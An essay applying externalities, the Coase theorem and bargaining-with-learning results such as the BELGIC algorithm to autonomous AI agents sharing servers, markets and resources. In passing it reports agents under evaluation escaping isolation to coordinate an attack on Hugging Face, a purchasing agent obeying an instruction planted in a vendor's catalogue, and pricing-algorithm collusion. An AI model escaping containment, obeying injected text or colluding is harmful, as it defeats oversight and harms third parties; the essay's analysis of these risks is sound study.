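# Externalities and the Coase theorem applied to autonomous AI agents

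## Externalities, the Coase theorem and the kinds of remedy

An externality is an effect of one party's action on another that the acting party does not take into account, because it neither pays nor is paid for it. Some externalities are harmful, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours, and others are useful, such as the pollination that a fruit grower gets free from the beekeeper next door. According to the Coase theorem, under strict conditions the parties can bargain their way to the outcome with the greatest total benefit to them, and they will reach the same outcome whichever of them had the legal right at the start.

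Economists developed the ideas of externalities and the Coase theorem for farms, factories and railways, but they also apply to autonomous AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little human direction. Such an agent usually works for a person or organisation, called its principal, and shares servers, websites and markets with agents that work for others. Its actions can cause other people to lose time or money, and its task may give it no reason to take those losses into account.

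### Private cost, social cost and Pigou's tax

The private cost of an action is the cost to whoever takes it. The social cost is the private cost plus the cost to everyone else. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) formally defines an externality as a gap between the two at the margin, meaning for one more unit of the activity. A factory owner deciding whether to run an extra shift compares the shift's revenue with the cost of wages and coal. The owner will run a profitable shift even if its soot costs the neighbours more than the profit, which leaves everyone taken together worse off.

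The English economist Arthur Pigou built a theory on this gap. His book *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) argued that self-interest puts resources to their best use only where private and social returns coincide. In his typical case of failure, selling a service to a customer also helps or harms third parties. The seller cannot charge them for the help or be made to compensate them for the harm.

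Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidise those that benefit them. This would internalise the externality, meaning that the party causing an effect would bear its cost or receive its benefit. Economists now use the term Pigouvian tax for a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others at the efficient level.

### The rancher and the farmer

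Forty years later, Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. When A harmed B, economists had asked how to restrain A, but Coase thought this was the wrong question because restraining A harms A. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," he wrote. One of his examples was a Victorian court case. A confectioner had run noisy machinery in his kitchen for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and found that the noise kept him from hearing his patients' chests. The noise hurt the doctor's practice, a ban would hurt the confectioner's trade, and neither man would have had a problem without the other.

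His main illustration is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will keep a third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than the other costs of keeping it. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the third steer gone, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping it. Keeping the third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he chooses the same herd size.

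The example also shows that the harmed party may be the one that should change its behavior, if it can avoid the damage more cheaply. In Coase's numbers, the farmer has a plot whose crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, for a profit of $2. If cattle do $3 of damage there each year, a liable rancher would rather pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the plot bare, and the farmer would accept.

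Pigou's tax can lead to a more expensive remedy than necessary. Coase gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. Faced with a $100 tax, the owner installs a device that stops the smoke and costs $90 a year to run, even though the residents could have avoided the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. Coase wrote that to prevent this, the government would also have to tax the residents for the costs their presence imposes on the factory.

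Many economists disliked the implications of this. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the dispute, quotes one critic who complained of an "amoralization of the externality issue" and another who remarked that by such logic the murder victim is "always an accessory to the crime". Medema replies that the theorem does not imply that victims should pay. That seems right, because the theorem concerns the total that the parties achieve between them, not who deserves to bear a loss. But anyone who wants the injurer to pay needs a reason other than the size of the total, at least where bargaining is free.

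### The two claims, worked on a shared server

The Chicago economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, though Coase did not think he was stating a theorem. Dozens of versions have circulated since, and Medema sorts their content into two claims. Both involve an entitlement, the legal or technical right to do something or to be free of it, from which bargaining starts. The law defines a rancher's entitlement, while a piece of software's may be only an access permission or a quota.

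The efficiency claim is that bargaining leads to the outcome with the largest joint surplus, which is the total gains minus the total losses of all the parties counted. The invariance claim is that this outcome does not depend on who initially held the entitlement.

Two AI agents that share a server can illustrate both claims. Agent A sends the server 0 to 3 units of requests and gains from the answers. Agent B runs its own jobs on the same server, and A's traffic slows them down. Gains and losses are measured in money.

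| Units A sends | A's gain | B's loss | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Left alone, A sends 3 units, because that gives it its largest gain, 12. The joint surplus is then 2. The third unit illustrates the externality, since it adds 2 to A's gain but 5 to B's loss. The joint surplus is highest at 2 units, where it is 5.

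Suppose A holds the entitlement and may send any amount. If they make no deal, A gets 12 and B loses 10, and these payoffs are the disagreement point. Cutting back from 3 units to 2 lowers A's payoff by 2 and B's loss by 5. B can therefore offer a side payment, a transfer made to change what another party does, and any sum between 2 and 5 leaves both better off. They have no reason to cut from 2 units to 1, because that would lower A's payoff by another 4 and B's loss by only 3.

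If B instead holds the entitlement, A may send nothing without B's consent. With no deal, both get 0. Sending 2 units is worth 10 to A and costs B 5, so A pays B some sum between 5 and 10. A third unit would be worth 2 to A, but B would want at least 5 for it, so A stops at 2 units, as before.

The entitlement affects how the money is divided. If the parties split the gain from the deal evenly, then under A's entitlement B pays 3.5, which leaves A with 13.5 and B with a loss of 8.5. Under B's entitlement A pays 7.5, and each of them finishes with 2.5. The total is 5 in both cases, but each agent is better off by 11 when it holds the entitlement, and principals will care a good deal about that difference.

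The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Deryugina and colleagues reproduce a short proof for two parties, in which one side makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose B makes the offer, and *g(h)* is A's gain and *l(h)* is B's loss when A sends *h* units.

- If B holds the entitlement, the most it can charge for level *h* is A's whole gain, *g(h)*. B therefore ends up with *g(h) − l(h)*.
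- If A holds the entitlement, B has to make good what A gives up by not sending 3 units, which is *12 − g(h)*. B therefore ends up with *g(h) − l(h) − 12*.

The two expressions differ only by the constant 12, which does not affect which level gives the largest value, so B proposes the same *h* both times. That level is also efficient, because *g(h) − l(h)* is the joint surplus. In the server example, B would propose 2 units and either charge 10 or pay 2. Each payment is at the end of its range that is best for B.

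### What the theorem assumes

Each step of the proof leans on something. Coase himself named only a few assumptions: the parties sell their goods in competitive markets, somebody holds the right to begin with, and dealing costs nothing. Decades of attempted refutations brought out the rest. A serviceable list is this:

- The entitlement is defined. If nobody knows whether A may send requests, neither agent has anything to sell.
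- Transaction costs are zero. These are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing terms, and monitoring and enforcing the deal.
- Information is full. B could work out its best offer only because it knew A's gains, and Medema concludes that the theorem needs everyone to know everything relevant about everyone else.
- Deals are enforceable. A must actually stop at 2 units after taking B's money. Coase took this for granted, as Deryugina and colleagues note, since his ranchers and farmers had courts.
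- There are no wealth effects, meaning that paying or receiving money does not change how much a party values the activity itself.

The last condition matters for the invariance claim. A poor household might pay little for quiet but demand a great deal to give it up if the law had granted it. The amount of noise after bargaining could then depend on who started with the right, even though either result would be efficient in that no further trade would help both sides. Coase thought such effects were normally too small to matter, but Medema observes that a theorem cannot rest on what is normally true. The server example avoids this difficulty because the gains and losses in the table stay the same whatever either agent has paid.

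The theorem also assumes that the parties are rational, meaning that they take a gain when they see one and do not value a thing more merely because they already have it. People often violate the second condition, and whether AI agents do too is an empirical question.

The main dispute has been over what counts as a transaction cost. If the term covers only meetings and paperwork, the theorem is false, because parties who can meet easily may still bluff, hold out for more and fail to agree. If it covers everything that can stop a good deal, including ignorance of the other side's position, the theorem is true, but seemingly only by definition. Medema uses the broad meaning and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense, and economists do not object to the others. That reply is logically fair, but for AI agents it is still more useful to separate information from the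 other costs. Two programs on one machine can easily exchange thousands of offers without either knowing what the other stands to gain.

### A benchmark, and the costs that were Coase's subject

Coase first argued the point in a 1959 article on radio frequencies. The journal's editor, Aaron Director, thought it was a mistake and asked him to cut it. Coase refused and, as Medema relates, defended it at Director's house before a group of Chicago economists that included Milton Friedman. By the end of the evening he had persuaded them, and Director asked for a fuller version, which became the 1960 article. The part they remembered, on bargaining without costs, takes up 14 of the article's 44 pages.

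The other pages drop the assumption that bargaining is costless. Coase used that assumption to argue against Pigou on Pigou's own terms. If economists assume a world without friction, they don't need a tax, because the parties would already have dealt with the harm by bargaining. Any case for a tax, a rule or another remedy therefore has to start from transaction costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs.

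When a deal would cost more to arrange than it would add to the joint surplus, the starting entitlement can decide the outcome. Suppose that any deal over the server costs 6 to arrange. No deal is worth making, because a deal can add at most 5 to the joint surplus. If A holds the entitlement, it sends 3 units and the joint surplus stays at 2. If B holds it, A sends nothing and the joint surplus is 0. In such cases, a court or administrator who assigns the right also determines how the parties use the server. Coase made this point about the judges in the old nuisance cases he discussed.

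Coase then considered the alternatives. One firm could buy up all the activities concerned and arrange them by order instead of by contract. The government could regulate, which he thought most promising when a great many people are involved, as with smoke. Or people could put up with the harm, which he expected to be the right answer fairly often because preventing it would cost more than the harm itself. He believed that economists overrated regulation, but added that this belief, even if correct, did not show where regulation should stop. Deciding that would take detailed study of how markets, firms and governments perform in practice.

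Medema treats the theorem only as a benchmark. No real situation meets its conditions, so it cannot be used to predict that people will bargain well or to argue that a government should not intervene. A failed bargain does not refute the theorem either, but it is often useful to ask which condition was missing.

A bolder reading, which Medema traces to the economist Harold Demsetz, treats transaction costs like any other costs. On this view, parties who stop bargaining when another deal would cost more than it brings have done as well as they could, so the result is efficient however high the transaction costs are. This preserves the efficiency claim, but outcomes with different joint surpluses can then both count as efficient. If each deal costs 6, both 3 units under A's entitlement and 0 units under B's are efficient, although the first leaves the agents with a joint surplus of 2 and the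 second leaves them with nothing. Anyone choosing between the two arrangements would still have to compare the totals, as Coase recommended.

### Market and non-market remedies

Remedies fall roughly into two groups. Market remedies work through prices or trade. They include bargaining with side payments, contracts that bind the parties to such payments, taxes, subsidies, and tradable permits, where an authority fixes the total amount of an activity and lets the parties buy and sell shares in it. Non-market remedies work without a price. They include prohibitions, limits ("no agent may send more than 2 units"), norms that agents follow without being paid, and common control, in which one owner runs both agents and so counts both columns of the table as its own.

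Coase drew the line differently in his Nobel lecture, grouping taxes and subsidies with regulation as forms of government action and contrasting them all with negotiation in the market. Deryugina and colleagues likewise describe taxation as a kind of government regulation. Both classify remedies by who imposes them, and an authority imposes a tax whether or not the taxed party agrees. If remedies are instead classified by how they change behaviour, a tax belongs with bargaining. An agent charged for each unit still chooses its own level by weighing its gain against the price, whereas an agent under a limit cannot choose to exceed it.

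Sorting remedies into prices and limits has a practical advantage for AI agents. A developer can add a price to the costs an agent already calculates, whereas a limit needs either an agent that obeys it or a server that refuses anything over it. Some remedies do not fit neatly into either category. For example, a court sets liability for damage after the harm has happened, but a party that expects to pay will treat it as a price beforehand.

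The remedies also differ in who needs to know the gains and losses. A and B need a fair idea of each other's gains and losses to reach 2 units by bargaining, but no outsider needs this information. An authority that uses a tax or a limit to reach the same level must know enough of the table to set it correctly. Coase doubted that any government could collect such figures for the people living around a smoky factory.

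## How AI agents impose uncounted costs on others

To apply the idea of an externality to AI agents, it helps to treat them as players in a game. Each agent chooses actions in an environment it shares with others, and each party has a value, meaning the total reward it can expect from that point on. Agent i's externality is the change in the summed value to everyone else when i takes its action instead of a baseline action:

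Eᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ Vⱼ(a, o) − Vⱼ(b, o) ]

Here *a* is the action agent i takes, *b* is the baseline action, *o* is what everyone else does (the same in both terms), and Vⱼ is the value to party j. A negative result means the action hurts the others on balance. Since values include future rewards, the formula also captures delayed harm, as when an agent's withdrawals today leave a shared reserve empty next week. The formula gives the effect on others, which is an externality only if agent i's own reward gives it no reason to take that effect into account.

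### The baseline problem

The formula requires a baseline, but the mathematics does not determine which one to use. Two natural candidates are doing nothing and taking the jointly best action. In the example of agents A and B on a shared server, the jointly best action is for A to send 2 units. The table shows A's effect on B relative to each baseline and the joint surplus lost when A does not send 2 units.

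| Units A sends | Effect on B, compared with sending 0 | Effect on B, compared with sending 2 | Joint surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 1 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −5 | 3 |

Sending 1 unit counts as a harm of 2 against one baseline and a benefit of 3 against the other, even though A's action and the slowdown in B's jobs are the same in both cases.

The last column follows *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which defines externalities for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *LOPT* compares the total reward under the jointly best actions with the total when one agent departs from them, including that agent's own reward. This suits its purpose of training a central planner that taxes the agents, but it measures waste more than harm to others. For example, sending nothing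 hurts nobody but has the worst score in the table because A gives up so much.

The choice between the two baselines matters less for steering A's behaviour than it seems. Going from 2 units to 3 costs B another 5 in both columns, so a charge based on either would discourage the third unit equally. But the baseline does affect who owes whom: A owes B something for every unit if the baseline is A doing nothing, while B owes A for any restraint below 2 units if it is the jointly best action. The baseline thus works much like an entitlement, and choosing one is partly a decision about fairness.

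Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline, since it may be the most dangerous option for an agent driving a car at speed. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a chosen default action, which need not be inaction. It also counts harms and benefits separately, whereas the formula above adds them into one total. Under that formula, an action that gives ten people 1 each and takes 9 from an eleventh has an externality of +1, even though it harms the eleventh person.

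### Why loyal agents still cause externalities

An agent can serve its principal perfectly and still impose costs on others. A loyal agent counts its principal's costs, and it counts other people's losses only as far as the principal cares about them, unless the developer has also trained it to weigh other people's welfare.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user gains a wider choice and gives up almost nothing. The restaurants hold tables for guests who will not come, and other diners find nothing free. The assistant has not malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone. The paper concludes that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough, because capable and well-aligned agents can still produce disastrous results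 together.

A test of loyalty will not detect this kind of problem, and may even reward it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes ways an agent can fail its principal while dealing with a counterparty. In its used-car example, the seller's agent fails if it reveals the seller's minimum price of $12,000 or gives in when the buyer threatens to walk away. The buyer's interests do not count, which is reasonable in a test of loyalty. Only one of the paper's categories extends beyond the two sides, and it covers third parties' confidences when the principal is, for example, a mediator or a patient.

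### Who bears the cost

"Everyone else" in the formula can include other agents, their principals, and people with no agent involved. Another agent is worse off when it does less well at its task, but its principal usually bears the actual loss, so anyone adding up the harm should count it only once. If B's slower jobs cause its principal a loss of 5, the total harm is 5, not 10.

A tally of costs can easily omit people who have no agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels the travel of another passenger, who may get no notice and have no way to correct the mistake. In a simulated game, such as those of Hua and colleagues, the total covers only the players' payoffs, so it would leave out this passenger's loss. An action that is "jointly best" in such a game is best for the players, but it may be bad for everyone else.

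### How the costs reach other people

AI agents can congest shared services. Each extra request delays the ones behind it, and the sender bears only a small part of the delay. AI crawlers put this kind of load on websites, and public services face it too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. For example, some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The effort of writing a claim used to limit how many people filed, although nobody had intended it to. AI removes most of that effort, but judges still have to read the claims.

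This evidence is limited because Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show how much of any surge AI caused, and because in almost all their cases people used a language model to write the text and did the rest by hand. Some of the extra claims presumably come from people with a good case whom the paperwork used to deter, so not every extra claim is a loss to society. The externality is the delay and strain that their claims cause for others.

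Congestion clears when the traffic stops, but a depleted stock may take a long time to recover. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same AI model draw on a shared energy reserve that renews itself. They ran the test with models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. Each agent had surplus electricity by day and needed power at night. It could store energy privately, cut its demand, add to the reserve or draw from it. Its instructions were to keep its own service running, and it could not communicate with the others.

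All three model families preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its maximum renewal rate. When demand was 10% or 20% higher, they all drew too much. By rounds 5 to 7 in the 20% condition, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest, and the agents that had overdrawn it faced the later shortages.

The externality only partly explains why the AI models failed to sustain the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained it if they valued each round 5% less than the one before. The AI models behaved as if they valued the future much less than those agents would, so they underrated the harm to themselves as well as ignoring the harm to others.

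Price effects need separate treatment because one person's loss can be another's gain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes two assistants trying to book the same lodging for the same dates. Suppose the host would accept $80, user A values the stay at $150 and user B values it at $120. If only B's assistant bid, it could get the room for $80, and B would gain $40. If A's assistant also bids, the price rises to $120, where B's assistant drops out. B loses the $40 gain, but the host receives $40 more, so the net change for everyone other than A is zero.

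Economists call an effect like this a pecuniary externality and usually treat it separately from other externalities, because what one party loses through the price, another gains, whereas a delay in a queue produces no matching gain. The price can even help, since here the room goes to the user who values it most.

But in 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the gains and losses from a price change cancel out only under special conditions. If information is imperfect or some markets are missing, for example because people cannot insure against every risk, a price change can move money from one party to another and also change the average quality of the goods that sellers offer, or how careful insured people are. These changes have costs and benefits that the price does not account for.

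AI agents could plausibly impose uncounted costs on others by causing a market crash. If many trading agents sell an asset at once and its price falls, people who borrowed against it may have to sell too, because it no longer covers their loans. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash in a market of agents could spill over into the human economy, citing the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused.

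AI agents can also harm third parties through information, because data about one person often reveals something about others. An insurer that sees a customer's genetic test also learns about the customer's siblings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this as an externality of inference, meaning that what a system learns about one person changes another's position. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives a hypothetical case in which government agents interact badly and accidentally disclose sensitive data about citizens. The citizens would bear the harm even though they neither chose nor instructed the agents.

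*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that agents can also affect people by changing what they believe, notice or want. The formula assumes that each party's values are fixed, so if an agent persuades someone to want something different, the result may depend on whether it uses the old preferences or the new ones.

Security damage can spread furthest from the original task. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models agents that use online accounts for their users, represents the cost to platforms and third parties as ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*). Here ρ₀ is the risk without safeguards, *i* is the investment in the agent's capability, and ρ₁ is how effectively that investment reduces risk in the model. If ρ₁ is 1, the first unit of investment halves the cost and the second reduces it to a third of its original level. A developer that bears none of this cost has too little reason to pay for either unit.

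In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Tracing the harm to its cause

Darapaneni and colleagues argued in October 2026 that harms from agents' actions are unusually hard to attribute and can become unusually large. Their example is a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that vendor forty times before the monthly review, at 20% above the market price. The rival's lost sales are an externality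 in the sense used here, but the overpayment is not, because the agent's own principal bears it.

The vendor's text, the software that passed it to the model, the model that followed it, the manufacturer's decision to let the agent place orders, and the long gap between reviews together caused those losses. The formula cannot divide the harm among them. There would have been no bad orders without the text, or if the model had ignored it. Measured against those baselines, the vendor and the model's developer are each responsible for the whole loss, so their shares add up to twice the harm. The formula can also undercount harm. If two agents each send enough traffic to crash a server, removing just one of them would not have prevented the crash, so each has an externality of zero.

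The scale of the harm comes from repetition. A clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, whereas an agent can repeat the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues include a factor for how far an error spreads when they estimate expected harm. However, the purchasing agent is an invented example, and they note that nobody has measured this factor for agents in use. The attribution problem seems better established because it follows from how these systems are built.

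To divide responsibility, investigators need a record that connects the agent's sources to its decisions and their effects. Shi and DiFranzo looked for such records and related safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an agent's action. Developers may have procedures that they do not publish, but a log that only the developer can read is of little use to the passenger with the cancelled trip.

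### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also do badly together when no one has a reason to impose costs on anyone else. Hammond and colleagues divide failures among several agents into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
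- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Externalities are most useful for explaining conflict, and they explain little about miscoordination. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor. They pass freely if both keep right or both keep left, but otherwise they collide and each loses 10. The formula gives an externality of −10 for a robot that picks the wrong side, but that robot already wants to avoid the collision because it loses 10 too. A charge of 10 would double its loss without helping it choose a side. A convention such as "keep right" solves the problem without any payments. One robot could also announce its choice, and it would have no reason to lie.

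Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two versions of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They trained one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules, which require drivers to move to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The failures came from incompatible rules, so more capable models following these rules would presumably also fail if they could not communicate. But Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict, because a more capable agent may also be better at pursuing its own interests at others' expense.

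Miscoordination and conflict can be hard to tell apart. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the drained energy reserve as a coordination failure and relate it to miscoordination, while Hammond and colleagues class the depletion of shared resources as conflict. "Coordination failure" often refers more broadly to any outcome that agents could jointly improve on but do not, so it can cover both. A useful test is whether an agent would still gain from the harmful action if it could predict what the others would do. A robot that can predict that the other will keep right also keeps right, but an agent that can predict that the others will spare the reserve can still get more power tonight by drawing on it. Conflict therefore seems the better label for the drained reserve, even though more patient agents would have restrained themselves.

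Collusion is different again because the agents may serve each other's interests very well. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Part of the higher price is a transfer from drivers to the stations, but some drivers will also give up trips that were worth more to them than the fuel cost to supply, and nobody gains from that. The higher price looks efficient if the joint surplus includes only the two sellers, so two agents can bargain successfully and still leave people outside the bargain worse off.

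## Bargaining between two agents that learn their payoffs

In the server example, B could work out what to offer because both agents knew the whole table of gains and losses. Real agents would rarely start with such a table. A would have to learn from experience what each request is worth to it, and B would have to learn how much each one slows its jobs. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) found that the Coase theorem still holds in this case in the long run, if the agents can pay each other and the one that receives the offers responds to them honestly.

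An earlier study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less motivated the question. Abildtrup, Jensen and Dubgaard found that the Coase theorem failed there, partly because the waterworks and the farmers had different information and behaved strategically.

### Learning and regret

The model is a game that lasts T rounds. In each round, each agent chooses one of K actions. The reward of the upstream agent, A, depends only on its own action, while the reward of the downstream agent, B, depends on both actions, so A's choice creates an externality for B. Rewards vary randomly around fixed averages that neither agent knows at the start. Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. An agent has to try the actions to find the good ones, and it earns less reward on average in each round it spends on a bad one.

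Regret measures that loss as the total reward an agent could have expected from always taking its best action, minus the total it could expect from the actions it took. Suppose A usually sends 3 units, for an average gain of 12, but spends 100 rounds trying 2 units, worth 10, and 50 rounds trying 1 unit, worth 6. Its regret is 100 × (12 − 10) + 50 × (12 − 6) = 500. An agent learns well if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One standard method, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, then picks the action with the highest score. Its regret grows roughly as √T.

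The joint loss applies the same idea to the pair. In the server example, the highest possible joint surplus is 5 per round, and the joint loss is that amount minus the joint surplus the agents achieve. Scheid and colleagues call the agents' behaviour efficient if the joint loss grows more slowly than T.

### Without payments, the loss grows with time

If B cannot pay A, the joint loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, however well both agents learn. In the server example, sending 3 units earns A at least 2 more than any other action, so each round in which A does something else adds at least 2 to its regret. If A's total regret is R, it sends 3 units in at least T − R/2 rounds. Each of those rounds yields a joint surplus of 2 instead of 5, so the joint loss is at least 3 × (T − R/2). Over a million rounds with a regret of 1,000, the loss is at least 2,998,500 out of a possible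 5 million. Better learning by A makes the loss larger, because A settles sooner on the action that hurts B.

The paper's example is a firm whose pollution harms another firm. The polluting firm sells *q* units at price *p*, its production cost is *c(q)*, and each unit does harm *h* to the other firm. On its own, it produces until its marginal cost *c′(q)* equals *p*. The joint profit also subtracts *hq*, so it is highest where *c′(q) + h = p*. The paper has a minus sign in front of the harm in this condition, which must be a slip, since the best output would then rise with the harm. With a price of 10, a production cost of *q*²/2 and a harm of 3 per unit, the firm makes 10 units on its own, but 7 would be best for the two firms together.

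This result depends on A pursuing only its own reward. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) describes a rule that lets any number of agents find the joint optimum without payments. The agents try actions at random for a while, use one-bit signals to report whether they are content, and work out their parts in the best combination from those signals. If one combination is strictly best, the joint loss grows only as the logarithm of T. But every agent has to follow the rule. On the server, A would gain by ignoring it and sending 3 units, so the method suits agents with a common developer better than agents that work for rivals.

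### With payments, the two regrets limit the joint loss

Now suppose that A holds the entitlement, and that in each round B may name an action and a payment, which A receives only if it takes that action. The smallest payment that makes A willing to take action *a* is

τ\*(a) = maxₐ′ v(a′) − v(a)

where *v* is A's average reward without payments. This is simply what A gives up by not taking its favourite action.

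| Units A sends | Smallest payment | B's loss from the traffic | B's result after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

B does best by buying 2 units, the efficient level, because its payoff always equals the joint surplus minus 12, as in the two-party proof.

The main step in Scheid and colleagues' argument is that the joint loss cannot exceed the sum of the two agents' regrets. With payments, A's regret compares its reward with its best response to the offer it received, and B's compares its result with −7. A's benchmark is at least 12 because A can ignore any offer, so the two benchmarks add up to at least 5 per round, the highest joint surplus. Any payment B makes goes to A, so the agents' actual results add up to the actual joint surplus. The two regrets therefore add up to at least the shortfall from 5.

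If both agents' regrets grow more slowly than T, so does the joint loss, even if each agent considers only its own payoff. This is the online version of the Coase theorem. The sum of the regrets can overstate the joint loss. If B pays 3 for something it could have bought for 2, its regret rises by 1, but the joint surplus is still 5.

Scheid and colleagues argue that the result also holds if B has the entitlement. B then decides what A may send, and A makes the offers. The long-run joint surplus is the same, but the agent without the entitlement has to learn what prices the other will accept, as well as pay them, and this can greatly reduce its payoff.

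### How BELGIC finds the prices

The argument so far shows that low regret for both agents is enough, but not that B can achieve it while A is still learning. Scheid and colleagues prove that B can, by constructing a two-phase algorithm called BELGIC (Bandits and Externalities for a Learning Game with Incentivized Coase).

In the first phase, B finds the price of each action by binary search. To price "send 2 units", B starts with the range from 0 to 12 and offers the midpoint, 6. A accepts, so the price is below 6, and B tries 3. A accepts again, refuses 1.5, accepts 2.25, and so on. After six offers the range is less than 0.2 wide and contains the true price, 2. Because A is still learning, a single response is weak evidence of the price, so B repeats each offer for a long batch of rounds and counts the refusals.

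In the second phase, B subtracts the estimated prices from its own rewards and uses the result as the reward in an ordinary bandit problem, which it can solve with UCB. B learns which of A's actions is worth paying for and which of its own actions goes best with that action.

B also adds a safety margin *m* to every price, which largely determines how fast the method can work. If B offered exactly the smallest payment A would accept, A would be indifferent and could refuse half the time without any regret. With the margin, A loses at least *m* each time it refuses, so if its regret is at most C√T, for some constant C, it can refuse at most C√T/*m* times. But B pays the extra *m* in every round in which A accepts, up to *m*T in total. Setting *m* in proportion to T^(−1/4) makes both the maximum number of refusals and the maximum total margin grow as T^(3/4).

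When A uses UCB, B's total regret has the same order, T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. B's average loss per round then falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. No algorithm for B can improve the exponent without assuming more about A. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* that for any strategy of B's, there is a game and a learner with regret of order √T for which B's regret is at least of order T^(3/4).

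### How long the search takes

A growth rate leaves out the constants, and here they are large. Scheid and colleagues suggest batches of T^(3/4) rounds and an accuracy of 1/T^(1/4), on a scale where A's average rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 5 million rounds, a batch lasts about 106,000 rounds and each action needs 6 batches. Ten actions need 60 batches, or about 6.3 million rounds, so the game would end before B had finished looking for prices. With a trillion rounds, which would last about 32 years at a thousand rounds a second, the search would take a tenth of the game.

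The guarantee is also useless at 5 million rounds. If B's rewards span a range of 1, the paper's formula limits B's regret to about 845 per round, far more than B could lose. The rule for reading A's responses fails too. It counts an offer as accepted if A refuses it at most L − C·L^(5/6) times, where L is the batch length. With the paper's value of C, about 176, C·L^(5/6) is 2.7 million, so the limit is negative and no offer could count as accepted. These are worst-case constants, and a developer could try much smaller ones, but the proof would not cover the result.

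The paper's simulation has 10 actions and 5 million rounds, so it must have used different settings from the suggested ones, but the paper does not state which. For example, batches of T^0.7 rounds would shorten the search to about 2.9 million rounds and still satisfy the paper's condition relating batch length to accuracy.

The simulation involves two firms. According to the paper, firm 1 does best by producing 5 units, while 8 would be best for both together, and the firms' choices converged to the joint optimum when firm 2 used BELGIC. But under the printed profit functions, firm 1's profit and the joint profit both peak at 10 over quantities from 1 to 10, so the firms would have nothing to bargain about. The formulas probably contain typing errors. If *x* is firm 1's quantity divided by 10, then profits of 2*x* − 2*x*² for firm 1 and 8(*x* − 0.6) − 16(*x* − 0.6)² for firm 2, with losses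 counted as zero, do give 5 and 8. In that version the externality is beneficial, so firm 2 pays firm 1 to produce more, and joint profit rises from 0.5 to 1.28. The simulation is some evidence that a version of BELGIC can work within a few million rounds, but it hardly tests the algorithm as the paper specifies it.

Most of this cost arises because B has to infer A's prices from A's choices. A could report what it has learned instead, but it would have a reason to exaggerate.

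### An agent that holds out for a higher price

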